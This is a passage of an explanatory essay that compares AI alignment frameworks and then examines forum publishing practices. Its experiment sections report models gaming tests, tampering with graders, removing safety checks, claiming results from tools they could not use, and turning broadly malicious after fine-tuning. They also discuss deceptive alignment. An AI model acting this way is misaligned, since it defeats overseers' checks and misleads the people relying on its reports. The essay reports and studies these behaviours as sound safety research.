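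The 2019 argument that varied tasks favor search gives a reason to expect this result, but it includes no prediction about which networks would learn to search. Shard theory doesn't rule out planning either. In the 2023 discussion of the maze agent, a member of Turner's team said that agents made of shards could choose actions by modeling the consequences, but doubted that they would search for ways to achieve one objective that stays fixed in every situation.

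Sokoban is a poor test of that difference because it rewards only one thing, so a network that always plans to put boxes on marked squares is consistent with both theories. Researchers could run a better test, modeled on CoinRun, by training a Sokoban network on levels where the marked squares are always in one corner, confirming that it plans, and then moving the squares. A mesa-optimizer with a single objective should plan competently to put boxes either in the corner or on the marked squares, and keep the same target in every level. A network with several shards should switch between the two targets, and choose the marked squares more often in levels that resemble its training. There is no known experiment of this kind, and no known public statement by Hubinger or Turner that the Sokoban results changed their minds.

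## Have experiments on language models brought the frameworks together?

Since 2025, researchers have found several kinds of behavior in language models that surprised many who study them. Supporters of simulator theory, shard theory and mesa-optimization have had the same results to explain, and they sometimes use one another's methods. The results have also changed some minds, mostly in favor of accounts based on personas. But most of the results fit more than one framework, and people usually explained them after the fact.

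### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short round of further training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about harming people or taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that it differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the model can still refuse direct requests for something harmful.

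In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They then tested every copy on 44 unrelated prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

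Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already had a representation of it.

Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A single rank-1 adapter can cause it. This is a very small change that adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to one of the network's weight matrices.

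### A toxic character

The OpenAI group used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning had changed. This second network breaks the model's activations into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable topic or style. Out of 2.1 million features, the group picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, tried adding each one to the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

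The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, and the group named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones the group examined. It also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Several of the other features related to sarcasm. The misaligned reasoning models sometimes named a character in their written reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

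Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this lowers the loss. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model's behavior gets worse in general. The change is easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time.

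A single villainous persona does not fully explain the results. Different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behavior, and no mixture matched the effect of any one feature. The models trained on code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

### How much this owes to janus

The idea that a language model contains many characters, and that training changes which one speaks, is close to janus's distinction between simulator and simulacrum. Wang and colleagues interpret the toxic persona as a "simulated character", but they don't cite *Simulators*. For the persona idea they cite Joshi and colleagues, who had suggested that a model's truthfulness depends on a mixture of personas learned in pretraining.

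Marks and colleagues at Anthropic cite janus and say the general idea is not theirs. One view they consider compares the model to the laws of physics, as janus did. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction to the subject, recommends janus's essay and Anthropic's as reading on the same concept. One commenter on Anthropic's essay thought it was a year or two behind the best understanding of language models, but praised it for not claiming originality.

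Anthropic's account also covers something that janus's essay mostly left out, which is what happens after pretraining. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over characters the Assistant might be. Each training example then counts as evidence about which one it is:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character).

Marks and colleagues support this with further work from 2025. Chen and colleagues found directions in a network's activations for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and both prompts and training data could move the model along them. Lu and colleagues found an axis with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The pretrained model already had this axis.

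Founders of other frameworks contributed to this research. Hubinger gave feedback on both the OpenAI paper and Anthropic's essay. The OpenAI group controlled the model by adding a direction to its activations, and they cite a 2024 paper for this method by Turner and others, some of whom had worked on the maze experiment. Some of the best evidence for an idea from simulator theory therefore came from using a technique that shard theorists developed.

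### Would the opposite result have fit too?

A commenter on Anthropic's essay argued that the persona account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, and very few are malicious. If fine-tuning on insecure code had left the model harmless, supporters could have said that it had become more like a typical bad programmer.

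A co-author replied that the training data don't look like ordinary carelessness. The critic disagreed, saying that badly taught developers write insecure code every day, and that people sometimes give every user of a computer full access to a file just to get rid of error messages. The co-author estimated that about a sixth of the examples include the command for this when nobody asked for it. He added that the model only ever fills in a few missing lines of a program, and that those lines always contain a vulnerability.

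Repetition weakens the argument from base rates. Suppose that one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious programmers leave a flaw in 90% of their answers while careless ones do so in 30%. One flawed answer raises the chance of malice only to about 0.3%. Ten flawed answers multiply the odds of malice by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes malice about 59 times as likely as carelessness. By the same arithmetic, 6,000 flawed answers should leave no doubt. But the co-author pointed out that broadly malicious answers are still quite rare in these models, though more common than before. The formula therefore describes the effect of training only loosely, unless the possibilities also include characters who write bad code but are otherwise decent.

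The co-author also said that he wouldn't have treated the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the persona account. That can be consistent with treating its presence as strong evidence for the account. If the result had a 20% chance under the persona account and a 1% chance under its rivals, observing it favors the account by 20 to 1, while its absence would have counted against the account by only about 1.2 to 1. But nobody is known to have written down the 20% beforehand, and the critic wanted forecasts of that kind. The co-author said that he and many others had doubted the persona view until they saw emergent misalignment, so they had not gone looking for evidence to fit a conclusion. The critic still thought that hindsight had influenced the argument, because the opposite result might have moved the same people toward the persona view just as easily.

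Later experiments are harder to explain both ways. Betley's group trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states. The critic admitted that this result was harder to spin. In mid-2026, Owain Evans, whose team works on emergent misalignment, told Qureshi about a stranger case on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Researchers trained a model on harmless facts about one person's tastes, such as a favorite soup and a favorite composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began identifying as him.

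These data contain no harmful behavior for training to strengthen, so the claim that training strengthens only what a model practices can't explain the result. Shard theory doesn't make that claim about language models, because Turner had said in 2022 that he hadn't analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained model. The result still favors simulator theory and its successors, which explain a model's behavior starting from what it learned in pretraining.

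### Explanations without characters

Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, explain the effect without referring to characters. They showed that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow domain, but this requires an added penalty based on KL divergence. The general form of misalignment achieves a lower loss on the training data, survives perturbations better, and has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. This resembles the 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training may favor general, compact solutions over long lists of special cases. A persona theorist can accept all of this and add that the general solution is easy to reach because the model already learned to represent villainous characters during pretraining.

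In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path training takes affects the resulting model. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a model that fit the data equally well but was better aligned in general, and found no strong example. This is a small piece of evidence against path dependence, the idea that the order of events in training shapes the result, which some readers see as one of shard theory's main contributions. But the study used ordinary fine-tuning, while shard theory is mainly about reinforcement learning, where an agent's early behavior determines which experiences it has later. Zhang and colleagues also found that they could use a model's activations on a test question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward. That fits the claim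 that fine-tuning brings out something already present in the model.

An Anthropic experiment counts against the strictest version of simulator theory. In the prompt, a user tells the model that a coin flip will decide its task, with heads for calculating a probability with dice and tails for writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result. A pure predictor should give heads and tails about equal probability, and the pretrained model usually did. After further training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was completing the user's message, not its own.

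Marks and colleagues then give explanations from three of the views they compare. The network itself may have acquired preferences, as in the mesa-optimization view. It may have learned to expect stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. They conclude that observations like this one don't help much in choosing between the views. A commenter asked how the persona account differed from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which heavy reinforcement learning gradually distorts the assistant's character. The co-author replied that seeking power or gaming an evaluation could come from a persona or from agency outside any persona, and that these two sources are hard to tell apart.

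### When cheating spreads

Emergent misalignment starts with training on deliberately wrong answers, but a company is more likely to cause similar damage by accident through reward hacking. The OpenAI group studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks because a weak grader didn't detect when it tampered with the tests. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time, while a version trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

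The cheating model scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, so it had not become broadly malicious. But it was more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. GPT-4o showed the same changes after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of cheating, and its toxic persona feature also became more active.

This is similar to the test-editing example, and the results fit all three accounts compared there. A persona theorist would expect some general dishonesty. A shard theorist would expect the habit to carry over to removing a safety check, which resembles editing a test. A model whose only objective was to complete its task would also remove the check.

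### Honest answers that teach cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports that a model cheated more after being trained only on honest solutions. The researchers had the model solve coding tasks under an instruction that encouraged hacking, and threw away every solution that cheated. They then removed the instruction and trained the model on the remaining solutions, including the reasoning written before each one.

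The reasoning still showed some influence of the instruction. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and in 20% the model noticed that one of the tests was wrong. The dataset had only 146 examples. One of the researchers reported checking many of them by hand and removing two or three special-cased solutions that the automatic filter had missed. When a reader asked how suspicious the reasoning was, the researcher sampled ten pieces and found two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven that looked innocent. The researchers concluded that training had strengthened thinking about hacks, even though no hack had been rewarded.

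Several commenters read this through shard theory, because the model learned a habit that did not help it earn reward. One thought the good parts of shard theory explained how policy-gradient training works, and that the field had needed the explanation. Another doubted the field had needed it, but credited shard theory with the idea that designers could shape an AI's goals by choosing carefully what to reward. A third point in the thread was that stories about deceptive alignment also usually depend on training strengthening deceptive thoughts, so a supporter of mesa-optimization could accept the result without changing their view. The same commenter complained that broad claims about shard theory's novelty distracted people from the scientific question of how path-dependent reinforcement learning is.

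### Why the instructions matter

Let x be a task, c the instruction in place when the model writes an answer y, and c′ the instruction in place when training makes that answer more likely. Training then increases

log π(y | x, c′) for answers y drawn from π(y | x, c).

Usually c and c′ are the same. When they differ, the model learns to behave under c′ as it used to behave under c. In the experiment with honest solutions, the filter removed the cheating answers but left the reasoning. There, c encouraged hacking and c′ was no instruction, so the model's default behavior moved toward how it behaved when encouraged to hack.

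In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz, Turner and Alex Cloud generated answers under instructions that discouraged misbehavior, then trained the model on those answers as if the instructions had permitted it. The model learned to behave well even with permission to misbehave. The method reduced four kinds of misbehavior: writing for the evaluation criteria at the expense of quality, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the grading function, and flattering the user.

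A related method, inoculation prompting, keeps the bad answers in the training data and changes only the request. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code during training, a model trained on the same code doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code on request isn't evidence of a bad character. In shard theory's terms, training strengthened the behavior only in contexts that include the request.

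Another explanation, which needs neither framework, is that training has little left to change when the prompt already asks for insecure code. Suppose the model gives an insecure answer a probability of 0.05 without a request and 0.9 with one, so that the request reduces the loss on that answer from 3.0 to 0.1. To separate this explanation from the persona account, researchers could compare two requests that make insecure code equally likely, such as one for a class on computer security and one for an attack on a customer. If character matters, only the attack request should spread misalignment, but if only the size of the loss matters, both should have the same effect.

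People can use these methods without settling the question. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) lists Turner, the founder of shard theory, among the people working on the method. It also lists "assume no mesaoptimisers" and "assume no simulated agents" among the method's assumptions, yet Anthropic explains the same method using a simulated character.

### Consistent errors and random ones

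Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a question that seems to bear directly on mesa-optimization. When a model fails, is it pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or is it just behaving erratically? They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance is how much its behavior changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share that comes from variance:

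incoherence = total variance / total error, where error = bias² + variance.

A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, while one whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1. The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on software repair and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety.

Errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. The fact that hard tasks take longer doesn't fully explain this. When Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half, errors in the longer half were much less consistent, although accuracy was about the same. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent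 on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

The measure has a weakness that is easiest to see in the software task, where each attempt passes or fails a set of tests. For a single test that the agent passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. An agent that improves from passing a test half the time to passing it 90% of the time therefore goes from 50% to 90% incoherent, though most people would call it more reliable. Consider three imaginary agents, each facing ten tests:

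| Agent | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the same test on every attempt | 0.1 | 0% |
| Deliberately breaks one test, chosen at random, on every attempt | 0.1 | 90% |
| Works perfectly, except that one attempt in ten fails completely | 0.1 | 90% |

The second agent is a saboteur that never misses an attempt, and the measure can't distinguish it from the third, which has accidents. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a consistent goal that the agent can pursue in several ways. That possibility doesn't explain the finding about longer attempts, because they scored about as well as the shorter ones.

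A low incoherence score doesn't show that an agent has a single goal. The researchers calculate bias separately for each question, so an agent made of shards, with a different but reliable habit in each situation, would look perfectly coherent. Simulator theory can explain high scores, because a model that draws a new character on each attempt will give varied answers. Neither a low score nor a high one would settle the dispute between shard theory and mesa-optimization over how many objectives a network has.

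Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Part of the bias comes from the model departing from its training objective, and part from the objective departing from what people wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which have known correct answers, but worry that it would dominate where the objective is badly specified. Reward hacking is such a case. The deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues feared would also be hard to detect by measuring errors, because a deceptive model makes no errors while it expects to be tested.

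The study did include one experiment on mesa-optimization, for which it cited the 2019 paper. The experiment trained transformers of various sizes to predict the steps of a simple optimizer moving toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, the models improved faster at heading for the right point than at following a steady path. This suggests that models learn the goal more easily than they learn to pursue it consistently. However, these models were copying the record of another optimizer's search. A network that compared its own options at each step might be able to detect and correct deviations from its path.

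### Do different models learn the same concepts?

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of ideal agents and makes no known prediction about any of these experiments. Supporters of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis rely instead on evidence that separate models come to represent the world in similar ways. Wentworth cites *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues. The Shallow Review's entry on natural abstractions lists it among the outputs of his agenda and leaves the space for critiques empty.

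Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, so they may share concepts because people do, and not because any capable learner would arrive at them. Two networks could also be similar on average and still differ on the one concept an engineer cares about. Measures of overall similarity also don't show whether a latent satisfies mediation and redundancy, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires. Comparing similar networks trained on independent sources, such as human text and raw sensor readings, would be a stronger test than comparing two chatbots.

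The persona experiments offer some indirect support. People could recognize what the toxic persona feature stood for, and many features keep their meaning when a pretrained model is trained further. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the later model, but this compares a network with an earlier version of itself. Marks and colleagues also warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to find more of them.

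One could also describe a persona as a natural latent. If a writer is malicious, a large batch of their advice about cars would reveal it, and so would a large batch about law. The malice would also explain much of what the two batches have in common. This would help explain why bad advice on so many subjects activates the same feature. It is a conjecture, since no known experiment has tested whether the toxic persona satisfies Wentworth's conditions, and the OpenAI paper cites neither him nor his theorems.

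If models do converge, their shared concepts would help engineers read a network. But Hägele and colleagues cite papers, including *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and others, 2025), as evidence that capable models' errors are becoming more alike too. Similar errors would weaken the check when a company uses one model to review another's work, because the check relies on the two making different mistakes.

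## Does publishing on forums keep the frameworks apart?

Journal referees usually ask how a new theory differs from existing ones. Most of these frameworks' founding texts appeared on forums, which don't require this review before publication. The frameworks may stay separate because forum readers reward an attractive new way of talking, and nobody has to do the duller work of comparing it with the old one.

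### From post to yearly review

An established user of LessWrong can publish a post without anyone reviewing it first. Authors can join their posts into a sequence to be read in order. Tags such as "Infra-Bayesianism" collect the posts on one subject. Someone who follows only one framework's tag will find explanations and criticisms of that framework but may never come across a rival.

Readers then vote. On the scale that jimrandomh and others set out, a normal vote is worth 1 or 2 points and a strong vote is worth 1 to 16, depending on the voter's karma (the points they have received from other users). A strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma is worth 9 points, as much as normal votes from nine newcomers.

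The Alignment Forum is harder to get into. The forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* puts full membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post there directly and promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint from a PhD student who had co-written a review of 70 interpretability papers but couldn't answer comments on it, because only the co-author was a member. Three applications for membership had gone unanswered. A moderator apologized, blamed a bug for the trouble with comments, and explained that members are more like curators than authors. Before the Alignment Forum launched, almost all the researchers its team consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because they expected poor comments. The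 team tied the site to LessWrong because earlier alignment forums had failed to attract enough regular visitors.

Since August 2021, non-members have found it easier to submit work to the AI Alignment Forum, which promises them a decision within three days and at least a sentence of explanation if it rejects the work. In the meantime, the post appears on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it. Membership therefore affects who sees a criticism more than whether the critic can publish it.

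Each year, LessWrong users review the previous year's posts. RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, reports that they published 5,330 posts in 2022 and nominated 339. Of the nominated posts, 168 were eligible for the final vote. Voters could mark a post as good, important or extremely important, for 1, 4 or 9 points. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that users also wrote 227 reviews, 31 of which won prizes of $50 to $200, totaling $2,900.

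### The career of one essay

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* went through all these stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Turner publishes the essay |
| 15 August 2022 | A comment links to it in a discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' framework |
| 7 September 2022 | A comment links to it under "Simulators," five days after janus's essay appeared |
| 28 September 2022 | Another user posts "Reward IS the Optimization Target," which ends up with −2 points |
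| 15 November 2022 | Turner withdraws his general claim about what reward reinforces |
| 18 September 2023 | Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods |
| December 2023 | The essay is fifth among the nominated posts |
| February 2024 | It finishes fifth in the final vote |
| 19 December 2025 | A new post argues that recent reward hacking doesn't refute it |

More than 200 posts and comments link to the essay, counting duplicates on the EA Forum. They include summaries of shard theory, a critique based on the heritability of human values, and posts from July 2026 about experiments on language models. Within about seven weeks, people had brought the essay into discussions of two other frameworks, but they did so in comment threads, where later readers would have trouble finding it. Natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism don't appear in any of the linking posts' titles,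 though a title is only a rough guide to a post's contents.

One review of the essay compared it with the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization. The reviewer had learned to repeat terms like "base optimizer" but didn't really understand inner alignment until reading Turner some months later. The reviewer was glad to avoid the four terms that combine "base" or "mesa" with "optimizer" or "objective." The forum's review process did therefore produce a comparison between frameworks, but the comparison was about which text teaches better and doesn't settle whether Turner or Hubinger is right about trained networks.

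### Do readers vote for new words?

"Simulators" is the best example for the view that publishing on forums keeps the frameworks apart. janus wrote it partly to name the general class of powerful text predictors, arguing that people had overlooked the class in part because it had no name. The post earned 631 points on LessWrong, but *Janus' Simulators* then explained it to the much larger readership of Astral Codex Ten, and at least one peer-reviewed paper later described language models as world simulators.

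"Simulators" did less well in the yearly review, where it was third among the nominated posts but fifteenth in the final ranking (*Voting Results for the 2022 Review*). It had eight reviews, and some voters may have changed their minds, although the ranking doesn't show who did or why. Turner's essay against dividing alignment into an inner and an outer problem finished two places above it. That essay disputes a rival framework's central distinction, so voters were evidently willing to reward that kind of argument.

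The scores of individual posts show a similar pattern. The central essay on shard theory has 266 points, LawrenceC's critical appraisal has 151 and the critique from heritability has 89, so readers preferred the original but didn't ignore the criticism. The −2 for "Reward IS the Optimization Target" is weak evidence, since a post can score badly because its argument is poor.

Turner's essay also fits the theory awkwardly because he was trying to replace the word "reward" with "cognition-updater." No piece that links to the essay uses the new term in its title.

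On the EA Forum, which uses the same software as LessWrong, one user commenting on *Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum* was astonished that insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders, and thought this would obviously encourage groupthink. Another user defended weighted votes as a way to keep up the quality of discussion when many new people arrive. But groupthink should leave a forum with one dominant framework, and LessWrong ended up with several. Weighted votes could explain the separation only if each framework had its own bloc of supporters who voted for its posts and ignored the rest. Outsiders can't check this because votes are anonymous.

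### Complaints from participants

*Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a 2019 post, reports that the vast majority of alignment researchers at a retreat rarely or never posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Its author hadn't had a chance to ask them why, and guessed at reasons including harsh criticism, downvotes, the effort of writing and the risk of leaving a record of being wrong. Several researchers then gave their own reasons.

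Rohin Shah said that most of the forum audience shared a set of assumptions he didn't hold. He called them "viewpoint X" and described them loosely as a focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, a demand that every idea connect by logical steps to a complete solution, a preference for precision over robustness to errors, and a habit of expecting an adversary. He didn't reject all of this. When he looked through about the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, he classed every one as viewpoint X.

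Shah had written a sequence on how AI systems might learn human values. He designed the first two chapters to lead readers with viewpoint X toward his own view, which he presented in the third, but the third chapter got fewer votes. He expected criticism from these readers to be of little use to him, yet he felt obliged to answer it. The lack of people on the forum with views close to his own discouraged him most. He had plenty of such colleagues at CHAI and could simply talk to them.

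Another participant compared unwelcome criticism to discussing how a shade of green affects an object's look and being told that green doesn't exist and blue is the only real color. Criticism from a rival framework often rejects the terms of the question in this way. A shard theorist who wants to know which shards a training schedule produces has little use for a long comment arguing that capable agents don't have shards.

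This was in 2019, before four of the five frameworks had appeared. Three years later, an essay attacking the idea that trained agents maximize reward was among the forum's most highly rated posts. Either the assumptions Shah described had weakened, or they had never been strong enough to keep such work from being rated highly.

A different complaint is that the forum rewards people for finding faults. A researcher who mainly publishes on arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before or without peer review, wrote that people in a field without a paradigm can either criticize somebody else's paradigm or find a useful new one. He thought nearly all the forum's discussion of MIRI-style work was criticism, and that social media dynamics rewarded it even on such a polite site. He said that engineers try to build on what others have done, whereas the forum reminded him of "a bunch of crabs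 in a bucket." After reading about 20 such posts, he could predict how the next would go.

If he is right, the frameworks should have criticized one another a great deal, but poorly. That doesn't fit well with the new-vocabulary explanation, which predicts that authors ignore their rivals. His remedy, that people spend their energy on new paradigms, wouldn't bring the frameworks together. A participant in the 2019 discussion gave similar advice for a different reason. He found that karma distorted his research taste, and he thought the field would gain more from people who found their own way into alignment than from people guided by what was popular on LessWrong. Such newcomers might avoid groupthink, but they would probably also bring more frameworks.

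### Discussions that leave no record

The effort of writing affects comparison between frameworks more directly. Shah once moved a public disagreement with Turner, about a method for limiting an AI's side effects, to private messages, and estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster. In public he would have had to justify each point in some depth, but in private he could state it and explain only what Turner disputed. Another researcher said that quick comments make their author look bad because they contain errors that people would forgive in conversation.

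Shah later posted a summary of what he and Turner had worked out. He doubted that their messages would help anyone else, and thought that even he might not understand them two months later. People in the thread suggested hiring a secretary to take notes on researchers' conversations, who could also take the blame for any mistakes. But anyone able to write good notes would soon be able to do their own research.

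Because of conversations like these, the founders know more about one another's views than their published posts show. Newcomers can read the founding texts but not the arguments that followed. The reading list for newcomers in the forum's FAQ recommended four sequences covering "several different paradigms," but none was a founding text of the five frameworks. One reader who began with the first sequence in 2021 found it a confusing introduction and didn't realize that anything important existed beyond the four.

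### What a journal would not have provided

The AI Alignment Forum justifies its design by arguing that journals and conferences may once have been the best way to improve discussion, but a forum can publish work immediately, let many readers rate its quality, and give everyone a link to it. The moderator who answered the complaint about membership added that alignment researchers hold far more of their discussion in public than researchers in almost any academic field.

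The record of these frameworks supports much of this. Habryka's objection to simulator theory appears directly below the essay it criticizes, along with Shah's defense. Wentworth publicly answered both long reviews of his work. Turner corrected his essay in place less than four months after publishing it, so anyone who opens it now sees the corrections. The forum discussion describes the role of straight-line distance in the maze experiment more cautiously than the paper does.

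A forum can also pay strangers to reassess an essay a year after it came out, which is hard to imagine a journal doing. In the comments on *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, one author said he was somewhat dismayed that critical reviews of his post had won prizes, though he respected the reviewers and didn't want them to lose the money. The process doesn't require reviewers to compare a post with its rivals, but the organizers could cheaply encourage this by offering a prize for it.

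### What Kirchner and colleagues measured

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, is the main attempt to measure what researchers publish where. The team collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. They used SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers, to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that related texts had similar lists. They then used a program called UMAP to shorten the lists while keeping related texts close together. The k-means algorithm then sorted the texts into five groups by assigning each text to the group with the nearest average, recalculating the averages, and repeating until the groups stopped changing.

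Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. Forum posts typically had very few authors. Six researchers wrote more than 60 pieces each. The team corrected an error in the published dataset that had made alignment papers on arXiv appear to have declined in recent years.

These results can't settle whether forums keep frameworks apart. The team submitted the study on 6 June 2022, before "Simulators" or the shard theory sequence appeared. It groups texts by subject, so two posts can fall in the same group even if neither author has read the other. With k-means, the researcher also has to choose the number of groups. Most importantly, if theorists write posts and experimenters write papers, any difference in how often they compare ideas could come from their subjects rather than from where they publish.

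Later work has used the study for other purposes. *AI Alignment Literature* (2022) describes a project to make the dataset searchable. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adopts the five groups and puts natural abstractions under foundational work, next to formal theories of agency. No known study has counted how often supporters of one framework cite another. Someone could collect the links and references in each framework's main texts and check whether links to rivals became more common after a framework moved from forum posts to papers.

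### Whether academics find the posts

Researchers who leave their work off arXiv also risk losing academic readers, who might have compared the frameworks with their own theories. The PhD student who complained about membership didn't want the interpretability review to appear only on LessWrong, which most academics would take for a site about rationality. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Alignment Forum.

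Turner's main claim seems to have had trouble spreading beyond the forum. He later complained that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had made the mistake the essay was about on a slide in an alignment workshop talk. A commenter suspected a misunderstanding, since Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio was talking about what the trained policy would do.

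Academics can cite forum posts once they know about them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites several blog posts and a shortform entry, the forum's format for brief, informal notes. Langosco and colleagues took two of their experimental designs from forum posts. But Wang and colleagues' paper on personas doesn't cite "Simulators."

### Did the 2019 paper fare better?

Mesa-optimization is the only one of the five frameworks that its founders introduced in a formal paper, so it offers a rough test of whether publishing on forums keeps the frameworks apart. Experimenters took it up readily, including Langosco and colleagues and, as late as 2026, Hägele and colleagues. Neither group belonged to a school of mesa-optimization. By contrast, Turner's own team ran shard theory's best-known experiment.

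The paper prompted no more comparison with rival frameworks than the posts did. The only known full reviews by outsiders cover frameworks that began on the forum. The main challenge to the paper from the founder of a rival framework is Turner's essay on inner and outer alignment, which is also a forum post.

One case can't prove much. The paper came out three years before shard theory, and its subject, the behavior of trained networks, suits experimenters better than Kosoy's theorems do. It also appeared on the forums, so it isn't a pure example of academic publishing.

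Some frameworks later moved into papers. Appel and Kosoy's paper and Aryal and colleagues' paper both make careful comparisons with the nearest academic alternatives, which are earlier regret bounds and Bayesian agents. Neither paper is known to discuss shards or simulators, and a referee in learning theory would have had no reason to ask for such a discussion.

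## Do small groups, funding and credit reward having a framework of one's own?

A referee can ask for a comparison with rival theories, but someone has to find time to write it. Very few people work on any one framework, and the people who hire, fund and teach them may want new ideas or more work on old ones. These pressures would apply wherever the researchers published.

### How many people there are

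The Shallow Review is an annual survey of technical AI safety. It estimates how many full-time workers each line of research has, counting two half-time workers as one. The table uses three editions, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*.

| Line of research | Edition | Estimated full-time workers |
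|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | 2025 | 1–10 |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2025 | 2–20 |
| Testing what models can do | 2023 | 13 at one organization, about 50 elsewhere |
| Testing what models can do | 2024 | More than 100 |
| Adjusting current models by training | 2025 | More than 500 |

These figures are rough. The reviewers say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects, and they spent about two hours on each entry. Still, the first and last rows differ by a factor of at least fifty.

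Of the five frameworks, only natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda behind infra-Bayesianism have their own entries in the 2025 edition. People who use ideas from mesa-optimization, shard theory or simulator theory are spread across subjects such as emergent misalignment, character training and tests for scheming. There is no known count of them by framework.

If one member of a two-person team spends a month learning a rival framework's mathematics, the team loses half its labor for that month, and the other member has nobody to check proofs with. Doing this for all four rival frameworks would take 4 of the team's 24 person-months in a year, or a sixth of its work. A company with 500 people on a subject could assign four of them to the same reading and lose less than 1% of one month's work. A month per framework may be too little, judging by how long the reviews of Wentworth's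 theorems took.

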